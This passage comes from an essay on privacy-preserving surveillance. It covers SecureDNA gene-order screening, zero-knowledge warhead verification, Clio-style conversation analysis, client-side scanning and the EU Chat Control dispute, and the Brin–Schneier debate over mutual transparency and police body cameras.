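No server holds the whole key. One version uses five key servers, any three of which can do the scrambling together. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a hacker controls any given server at a given time. If a single server held the key, the chance of exposure would be 1 in 20. With five independent servers, the chance that the hacker controls at least three is about 1 in 860. The servers also change their shares of the key regularly, so a hacker can't collect them one by one over several years.

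Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused 0.41 per cent of the genes, and every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. They estimate that the system would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run.

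These results are impressive, but they come from the system's developers and show only that the system rarely mistakes harmless DNA for dangerous DNA. The refused genes had presumably gone to legitimate laboratories. SecureDNA lets researchers attach a digital permit from a biosafety officer to such orders. When someone uses a permit, the system notifies the officer, the head of the laboratory and the institution's lawyers. A few researchers lose some privacy, but everybody else's orders stay secret.

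Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a serious weakness without breaking the cryptography. The key servers and the database could not reliably confirm who was contacting them, so an attacker could in some circumstances have avoided the limit on requests that protects the list. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed this. Sherman and colleagues also point out that one organisation, the SecureDNA Foundation, generates the key and issues the certificates that the rest of the system relies on. Splitting the key reduces the damage a hacked server can do, but users still have to trust the foundation.

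### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Nuclear disarmament inspectors face a similar problem. If a treaty requires a country to destroy 1,000 warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects it hands over are real warheads, but no government will let foreigners study its bomb designs. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in "A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification".

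The inspectors choose a reference warhead, perhaps from a missile on active duty, where a country is unlikely to keep a fake. They then check whether each object the country hands over is identical to it. *ZKPs*, a 2020 survey of zero-knowledge methods, illustrates the check with photographic film. The country secretly exposes two films to a negative image of the warhead and seals them in boxes. The inspectors put one film behind the reference warhead and the other behind the object they are testing, and shine radiation through both. If the object is genuine, the positive image cancels out the negative and both films come out a uniform grey.

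Suppose a film should show 1,000 counts of radiation at every point, and a real warhead lets 300 through at one of them. The host loads that point with 700 counts beforehand, so the inspectors see 1,000 without learning either the 700 or the 300. If a fake lets 450 through, they see 1,150 and know that something is wrong.

A dishonest host could prepare one film to suit the fake, but the inspectors decide at random which film goes behind which object. The host has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection once, and less than one chance in 1,000 of doing so ten times in a row.

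*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment using detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The test objects were arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes, so the experiment showed that the physics works, but not that two mutually suspicious governments would accept the equipment.

The comparison can't show how many warheads a country has. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype for tracking them. Governments make digital records that they can't alter, then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the records comply with the treaty. The prototype has run only in simulation, and it still needs to work for more than two countries. It can't reveal a warhead that a government never declared, so inspectors would also have to look for secret stores and factories. Still, these methods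 could make governments more willing to accept the inspections Bostrom wants, because inspectors would learn much less that could help an enemy.

### Watching patterns and places

AI companies want to detect misuse of their models, but users don't want employees to read their conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding patterns across millions of conversations. A model summarises aspects of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and is instructed to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system then discards small groups, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts might learn that many people are asking for help with tax returns, but not who they are.

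Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with about 94 per cent accuracy in a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew. Anthropic has since used it for a series of reports on how people use AI at work.

Clio's privacy depends on several imperfect filters rather than encryption, and a model still reads the original conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from this kind of system. In 2025 researchers at Google built an alternative called Urania, which uses differential privacy to mathematically limit how much its results can reveal about one person.

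Stronger privacy makes both systems less useful for catching a lone attacker. *CLIOPATRA* gives an example in which Clio keeps only groups of at least 50 conversations. Somebody who asked for help with a weapon in 20 unusual conversations might not appear in the results, while a fraud involving thousands of accounts would be easy to see. To catch the attacker, the company would have to check individual conversations, as Anthropic's biology filters do.

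Wastewater monitoring also protects people's privacy because each sample combines waste from many people. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in sewage from a London treatment works that serves about four million people. They offered a booster vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine, without knowing who was infected.

The anonymity of sewage monitoring depends on the size of the area sampled. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found coronavirus in the sewage from a single dormitory. It then tested the 311 people who lived or worked there and found two who were infected. That was a reasonable response to an outbreak, but officials could use the same method to look for illegal drugs, building by building.

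Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample, rather than testing only for known pathogens, and look for anything becoming exponentially more common. This might reveal an unknown virus, which could give defenders more time to make a vaccine, but it would detect the virus only after people were infected.

### Could surveillance protect liberty?

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial". He imagines a system that would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. He uses "provable" to mean very strong assurances, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. The whole guarantee couldn't be proved mathematically because it concerns the real world.

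He is optimistic partly because companies such as Apple and Google seem to have done relatively little harm with the enormous amount they know about people. He thinks Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average East German. The companies' record is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if a hostile government took control of the data.

His other, better reason is that designers have hardly tried some obvious ways to prevent abuse. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and few have divided the work among organisations with different motives. SecureDNA's separate key servers are a small example of what designers could try.

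Nielsen admits that "beneficial" still needs a definition and that learning how to build such a system would take extensive research. He also says it isn't clear that any benefit of Bostrom's surveillance would outweigh its downsides. Provably beneficial surveillance is still a research goal, and no known system achieves it for a whole population.

### The scanner in the phone

Client-side scanning is the closest anyone has come to trying to monitor only the dangerous activity. Software on a phone or computer checks its owner's files or messages for forbidden content, mainly images of child sexual abuse. Many companies already look for these images on their own servers, but they can't do so when messages are end-to-end encrypted. Client-side software can still find them because it checks a picture before the device encrypts it.

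The method resembles SecureDNA's. A child-protection organisation supplies hashes of known abuse images, and the phone compares its owner's pictures with them. The hashes still match after small changes to a picture, such as resizing. Pictures that don't match stay private, but if the software finds a match, the company may check it and report the owner to the authorities.

In August 2021 Apple proposed a carefully limited scan of users' photos. It would have searched only for known images of child sexual abuse and used cryptography to hide everything else from Apple. People could have avoided the scan by not backing up their photos to Apple's servers, and Apple would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches.

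In *Bugs in our Pockets*, fourteen computer security experts (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) argue that even Apple's design was neither secure nor trustworthy. They think scanning everyone's devices amounts to bulk interception, because the software searches people without a warrant or any reason to suspect them. It could also search files that their owners never intended to send.

They worry most that the search would expand. Neither a phone nor its owner can determine whether a hash represents an abuse image or a political cartoon. Only a policy decision would stop a government from adding other pictures to the list, and a software update could extend the search to text, sound or video. Hackers and foreign spies would also have a strong reason to infiltrate the organisation that maintained the list.

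Searching text would be less accurate too. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses to look for references to drugs and guns. Searching everyone's phones for those words would probably flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers.

Apple postponed its plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. By then the European Commission had proposed a law that could have required companies to scan encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected that part, and the member states did too after years of negotiation, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

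The EU is still negotiating the rest of the law, which critics call "Chat Control". Temporary rules let companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, are exempt. The member states want to make voluntary scanning permanent. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and particular users, and to require a judge's approval.

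*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) gives the arguments for narrow and wide scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organisation, says that matching known abuse images works and preserves privacy. Other campaigners want companies to be able to look for every form of abuse. At least nine governments agree, and would allow scanning for uncatalogued images and for adults grooming children. Software can find known images just by comparing hashes, but to find new ones it has to classify what a picture shows, and to find grooming it has to analyse the meaning of a private conversation. A wider search would therefore cover more crimes but also produce more false alarms.

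In June, negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt encrypted messages from scanning. But Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which is chairing the member states' talks, would remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow scanning on people's devices. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026 but still disagree about the main points.

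The dispute shows that the limits on monitoring are political and that people have to keep defending them. It doesn't prove that narrow monitoring always expands, since the EU has so far refused to require the scanning of encrypted messages.

### Who writes the list?

SecureDNA and Apple's scanner both compare hashes with a list that most people can't read, but SecureDNA is much less dangerous. It receives only DNA sequences, so no change to its list could make it search for political opinions. A phone contains messages, photographs and notes, so Apple's scanner could be changed to search for almost anything. The safest way to confine monitoring is therefore to limit what the equipment can observe, instead of relying only on a promise about what it will look for.

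Even SecureDNA's list could expand within biology. A government might add the genes of a crop it disliked, or a company might want to block sequences it had patented. Baum and colleagues tag each hazard by region so that refusals follow local rules. This is practical, but it gives each government some influence over what its scientists can order.

Secrecy makes abuse of the list harder to notice. The certificate proves that the database checked an order against a particular version of the list, but not that everything on the list is dangerous. This was not yet a problem in the prototype, because all the hazards were public, but the system could also hold new hazards that almost nobody is allowed to see. Several independent scientists could approve each secret addition, though they would have to agree quickly when somebody discovered a new threat.

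Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools can also serve bad purposes. A dictator could use a perfectly encrypted system to learn which citizens had criticised him and nothing else about them. The system would satisfy input privacy, but he could still imprison those citizens.

Cryptography is also too expensive for the Panopticon. Homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. If it made analysing sound and video from one camera 1,000 times more expensive, the annual cost per person would rise from about $600 to $600,000. The tag could analyse the video itself and transmit only alarms, but this would be a form of client-side scanning, and a software update could change what triggered an alarm. People might not trust the limits on monitoring either, as Karpa's survey in Kazakhstan suggests.

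The hardest problem is a danger that nobody has listed. *CRC-Screen* (2026) notes that AI-designed proteins can already work in the same way as known ones but differ enough to escape ordinary screening. SecureDNA predicts some variants of known hazards, but Baum and colleagues expect new designs to weaken it gradually. They suggest storing hashes of past orders, which trusted parties could unlock after a catastrophe to find out who ordered the DNA. That might deter some attackers, but not those in the apocalyptic residual.

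Structured transparency works best against a known weapon with a distinctive ingredient or design. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the authorities could describe what they were looking for only after they learned how the bomb worked, and even then they would need sensors wherever somebody might build one. Before the discovery, they could either keep detailed records of everyone's activities in case a dangerous pattern became clear later, or accept that narrow monitoring would probably miss the first attack.

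## Would it help if citizens could watch the state in return?

A promise to look only for weapons is worth little unless people outside the system can tell when its operators break that promise. Judges and auditors can do some of the checking. A more radical idea is to let every citizen watch the people who run the cameras.

### Two cities full of cameras

The science-fiction writer David Brin makes the best-known case for this in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book *The Transparent Society* (1998). He describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post and hardly any street crime. In the first, only the police can see the pictures. In the second, homes stay private, but anyone can view any public camera on a wristwatch. Citizens can also look into the police station and the camera control room to make sure the staff watch only for violent crime. An officer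 arresting a shoplifter follows the rules carefully because strangers may be watching.

Brin thinks these are the only options. Cameras keep getting smaller and cheaper, and he expects the rich and powerful to have them whether or not the law allows it. A ban might only make ordinary people wrongly believe that nobody was watching them.

He was right that cameras would spread, but too impressed by their effect on crime. He reports that after King's Lynn in England installed 60 cameras, crime in or near the areas they covered fell to one seventieth of its earlier level. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), Piza, Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent on average.

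A third possibility is that public access might limit surveillance by making officials less keen on it. In 2025 Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley, two small cities in Washington State, switched off their Flock licence-plate cameras after a man requested the pictures under the state's public-records law. That November a judge ruled that the pictures were public records. The cities preferred, at least for a while, to have no cameras rather than cameras whose pictures anyone could see.

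### Pointing a camera at the guards

In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) gave that name to the practice of recording those in authority from below, from the French words for "under" and "to watch". Their best-known example is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police beating Rodney King, which led to a trial of the officers. They call it "coveillance" when ordinary people watch each other.

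Five performances took place in 2001 in the streets, shops and malls of a large Canadian city. The performers wore cameras, and projectors or screens that showed people their own pictures. Passers-by on the street rarely minded, especially if the equipment seemed to be advertising something. Shop staff and security guards often minded, most of all in places with many surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellery shops. When performers asked about the dark domes on the ceilings, one employee said they were temperature sensors and a shop owner said they were light fittings.

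The objections faded when the performers seemed to have no choice about wearing the camera. Some said they couldn't remove it or that their job required it. Others spoke loudly to a supposed boss through a headset. Most of the guards then let them carry on.

These performances were closer to street theatre than to a controlled experiment, so they can't show how common such reactions are. But Mann and colleagues had expected guards to object more to the challenge to their authority than to the pictures, and the guards' reactions were consistent with that. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain officials by filming them, because people who filmed on their own initiative met the most resistance.

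### Does equal visibility favour the stronger side?

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Privacy and Power* that mutual disclosure doesn't work between unequal parties. In his example, a police officer who sees someone's identification can search databases, create a police record or add the person to a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the citizen no comparable power.

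He suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much they gain from new information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone's information rises from two units to ten. Someone with an exponent of 1 goes from 2 to 10, while an institution with an exponent of 3 goes from 8 to 1,000. Both gain, but the gap between them grows from 6 to 990.

Schneier therefore wants openness for government but not for ordinary people. He describes Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective who questioned him denied under oath that he had done so. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective was charged with perjury.

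Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replies that powerful people also gain more from secrets, so a society full of secrets would favour them even more. He says citizens can increase their own power by joining campaign groups, and can set powerful groups against each other, as when regulators take on large companies. He asks who would decide which people were powerful enough to need watching. He expects the powerful to write the definitions and exploit every exception, and he challenges Schneier to name any elite that ever let itself be stopped from watching others.

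Brin and Schneier agree about pointing cameras at the police but disagree about whether everyone else must be visible too, and on this Schneier has the better argument. A law can avoid having to define an elite by naming particular jobs and situations, such as a police interview or a meeting between a legislator and a lobbyist. Brin makes a good point about campaign groups, but they can work with records of what officials do and don't need to see into their neighbours' lives.

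### Public streets and private messages

The economist David Friedman (2002), in *Future Imperfect*, doubts that a government would ever build Brin's second city. Whoever ran the cameras could argue for exceptions, or leave parts of a police station uncovered, supposedly by accident. He thinks private cameras might do better, if people could buy and sell the recordings.

Another difficulty is that AI has made convincing fake videos easy to produce. These do more harm to citizens watching the state than to state surveillance. Friedman notes that a government that trusts its own staff can still use its footage to find dissidents. But a citizen who accuses an officer has to convince a court that the recording is genuine. A camera can add a digital signature to prove that it made the recording, but its owner can point it at a screen that is showing a fake.

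He also considers a world in which physical actions are entirely public but encryption keeps communication entirely private. People could still find a hit man online, but they might not be able to afford one, because each hit man would go to prison after his first murder.

Buterin has adopted a version of this. In 2018 he described himself as "considerably more pro-privacy" than in earlier years, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Founder Vitalik Buterin Shifts Stance on Privacy*. marshalcrypto's *The Digital Cypherpunk Renaissance* (2025) reports that his 2025 essay on privacy ends with a vision inspired by Friedman, in which strong privacy online makes up for greater openness in physical space, so that people stay free while violence falls. ForkLog reports that he rejects Brin's more thorough transparency partly because its supporters expected people to become more tolerant, and he thinks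 tolerance is declining.

The compromise depends on rooms staying private, because a camera the size of a mosquito could get around encryption by watching someone type, as a freedom tag would. Friedman's low-tech solution is to type under a hood.

### Do officials behave better on camera?

Police body cameras provide the best measurements. In *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2019), Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock describe a trial that randomly assigned 2,224 officers in Washington, DC to work with or without a camera. Over at least seven months, the cameras had no detectable effect on how often officers used force or received complaints. But officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, and bystanders could film anyone, so the trial may have missed part of the effect of being recorded.

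Later reviews are a little more favourable. In *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officers and Citizen Behavior* (2020), Lum, Koper and colleagues combined 30 studies and found no consistent effect on the use of force. Complaints fell, though it was unclear whether officers were behaving better or people were just complaining less. In *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* (2021), Williams and colleagues estimated that cameras reduced complaints by 17 per cent and force by almost 10 per cent.

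The officers' control over the cameras may explain some of the disagreement. In 2016, Barak Ariel and colleagues reanalysed ten trials. Officers who kept to the rules about recording used force 37 per cent less than on shifts without cameras, while those who chose when to record used it 71 per cent more. The researchers made this comparison after the trials, so differences between the police forces might explain part of the result.

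Police departments also control who sees the recordings. ProPublica looked at 79 killings by American police that body cameras recorded in June 2022. About a year and a half later, the public had seen footage of only 33. Body cameras are therefore a weak test of Brin's idea, which requires people outside the police to have access.

Bystanders' phone videos are a better test, and the American immigration raids of 2025 and 2026 provide several cases. In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, included videotaping agents on operations when she described violence against them. In October, soon after the Justice Department pressed Apple to remove an app that showed where agents were, Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app that archived people's videos of immigration agents, from its store.

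In Chicago, journalists and protesters sued over the force agents were using against them. Judge Sara Ellis ordered agents who had body cameras to switch them on. In November she found that Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol commander there, had admitted he lied about being hit by a rock before he used tear gas. An appeals court soon suspended her restrictions on the agents as too broad.

On 24 January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached the agents with a handgun. Bystanders' videos appeared to show that he was holding a phone and that an agent removed a gun from his waist just before the shooting. Within days, the government moved Bovino out of the city and the Justice Department opened a civil rights investigation.

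The cameras didn't prevent the shooting, and filming was dangerous for the man holding the camera. But the videos made it much harder for the government to maintain its account. They mattered because journalists could publish them and officials still had to answer to courts and voters. In a country without those institutions, the same videos might only have helped the police find the people who made them.

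Even American courts don't always protect people who film the police. In 2008 Brin wrote that judges threw out arrests for recording the police "every time". But in 2021 a federal appeals court stopped a man from suing Denver officers who, he said, had searched his tablet for a video of them punching a suspect. The court held that the right to film police had not been clearly established there in 2014, when the incident took place.

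### Watching the operators of the Panopticon

Opening every freedom tag to the public would restrain its operators but do terrible damage to privacy. Publishing a log of the operators' searches would do much less damage. One of Schneier's readers suggested a similar log in 2008. It would record every police search, as well as every search of the log itself, and any citizen could check it.

Flock's network shows that logs can reveal how police use surveillance without making the movements of millions of drivers public. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used search records to report that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion.

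Another reader objected that the police could keep a secret list on paper. The first reader replied that paper lists have always existed and don't scale, because only a few people can use and update them. That is a fair answer about paper, but a government that controls the software could leave some searches off the log, so an independent organisation would have to keep the log.

The log would also have to omit some entries, because showing exactly what had triggered the software could help attackers. As with secret evidence of an emergency, the public would have to trust whoever checked the missing entries.

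Public scrutiny might also make the officers worse at their jobs. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who have to work in full view of non-experts become less able to use their expertise. A freedom officer who expected millions of people to criticise every missed attack might send the police to every ambiguous case.

### Would mutual watching catch a hidden plot?

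A public that could keep the police honest might still fail to notice somebody building a bomb. Homes are private in Brin's second city, so the attacker in "easy nukes" could build the bomb at home. After leaving home, the attacker could use the public cameras to see where the police were. Letting the public watch inside homes too would be even more dangerous, because anyone who watched someone build a bomb successfully could learn how to do it.

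Friedman's compromise has a similar problem. Hit men would be rare under it because they would expect to go to prison, but the people in the apocalyptic residual don't care about prison and need to succeed only once. If the weapon were a virus, the compromise would make the laboratory work public, but that work might look innocent while the evidence of a plot stayed private in encrypted messages.

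Citizens are more useful when they report what they learn from people they know. The New America Foundation found that tips from families and communities started far more terrorism investigations than bulk phone records did. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert found that even among 119 lone-actor terrorists, about 64 per cent had told family or friends that they intended to act. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", evaded the FBI for 17 years until his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing in his manifesto.

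That is still far from the reliability needed against a Type-1 weapon. If half of the friends and relatives who knew told the police in time, and the police stopped everyone reported to them, about two-thirds of the attackers would still get through.

The police also have to act on what they hear. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, and neighbours complained about the smell. Officials took samples, but nobody identified the anthrax until years later. In July 1994 people living near the cult's compound complained of fumes, and by November the police had found traces of a sarin by-product in the soil there. The cult attacked the subway the following March.

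Citizen reporting has a better record against governments. The physicist Joseph Rotblat called it "societal verification" and proposed that disarmament treaties give citizens the right and duty to report violations. In 1989 the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described a huge biological weapons programme that broke the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Russia had secretly developed new nerve agents while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities jailed him, then dropped the case in 1994. An Iranian exile group publicised the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, though its information may have come from an intelligence agency.

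If each person who knows about a project had a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, a team of five would have about a 5 per cent chance of exposure in a year, while an institute with 500 informed staff would have a chance of over 99 per cent. The real chance per person must often be much lower, since the Soviet programme ran for more than 15 years before Pasechnik defected. Still, reporting is most likely to reveal large state projects, which domestic surveillance does little to restrain. It would support the inspections of governments that Bostrom wants, but it can't replace other ways of detecting lone attackers.

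Whistleblowers also need privacy. If Pasechnik had worn a freedom tag, the Soviet authorities could have learned of his plans before he left. Plotters could use the encrypted channels that Buterin wants to protect, but a whistleblower could also use them to warn others about the plot.

### Who loses when everyone can see everyone?

Brin thinks openness would protect privacy between neighbours. In a restaurant, for example, other diners notice anyone who leans over to eavesdrop, and most people consider snooping worse than anything they might overhear. If paper screens separated the tables, a snoop could listen through them without being caught.

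The analogy works if the other diners disapprove of the snoop, but it works badly for people they dislike. A reader of Schneier's essay gives the example of a gay person or an atheist living among Southern Baptists. Learning that a neighbour is an ordinary Baptist gives that person nothing to bargain with. Being outnumbered makes the imbalance worse. In a city of a million people, a minority of 1 per cent has 10,000 members. If only 2 per cent of everyone else wanted to harass them, there would be about two hostile watchers for each member.

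Seeing how varied their neighbours are might make people more tolerant, as some people hope, but people would have to reveal their differences first, and each has a reason to wait for somebody else to start. *Privacy and Policy* describes a "conformity trap" in which everybody wears a hat although most people privately think hats are stupid. Practical Ethics' *Panopticon Problems* asks whether the main danger of a transparent society might be purists rather than the loss of privacy. A few determined purists could keep a trap like this going by punishing the first people to take off their hats.

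Friedman expects people in Brin's city to guard their expressions and speak blandly or cryptically, as people did in Samoan houses where several families lived without walls, though the villagers at least knew who might be listening. Under the Washington State ruling on licence-plate pictures, a record that helps a resident check on the police could also show a violent man where his former wife parks her car.
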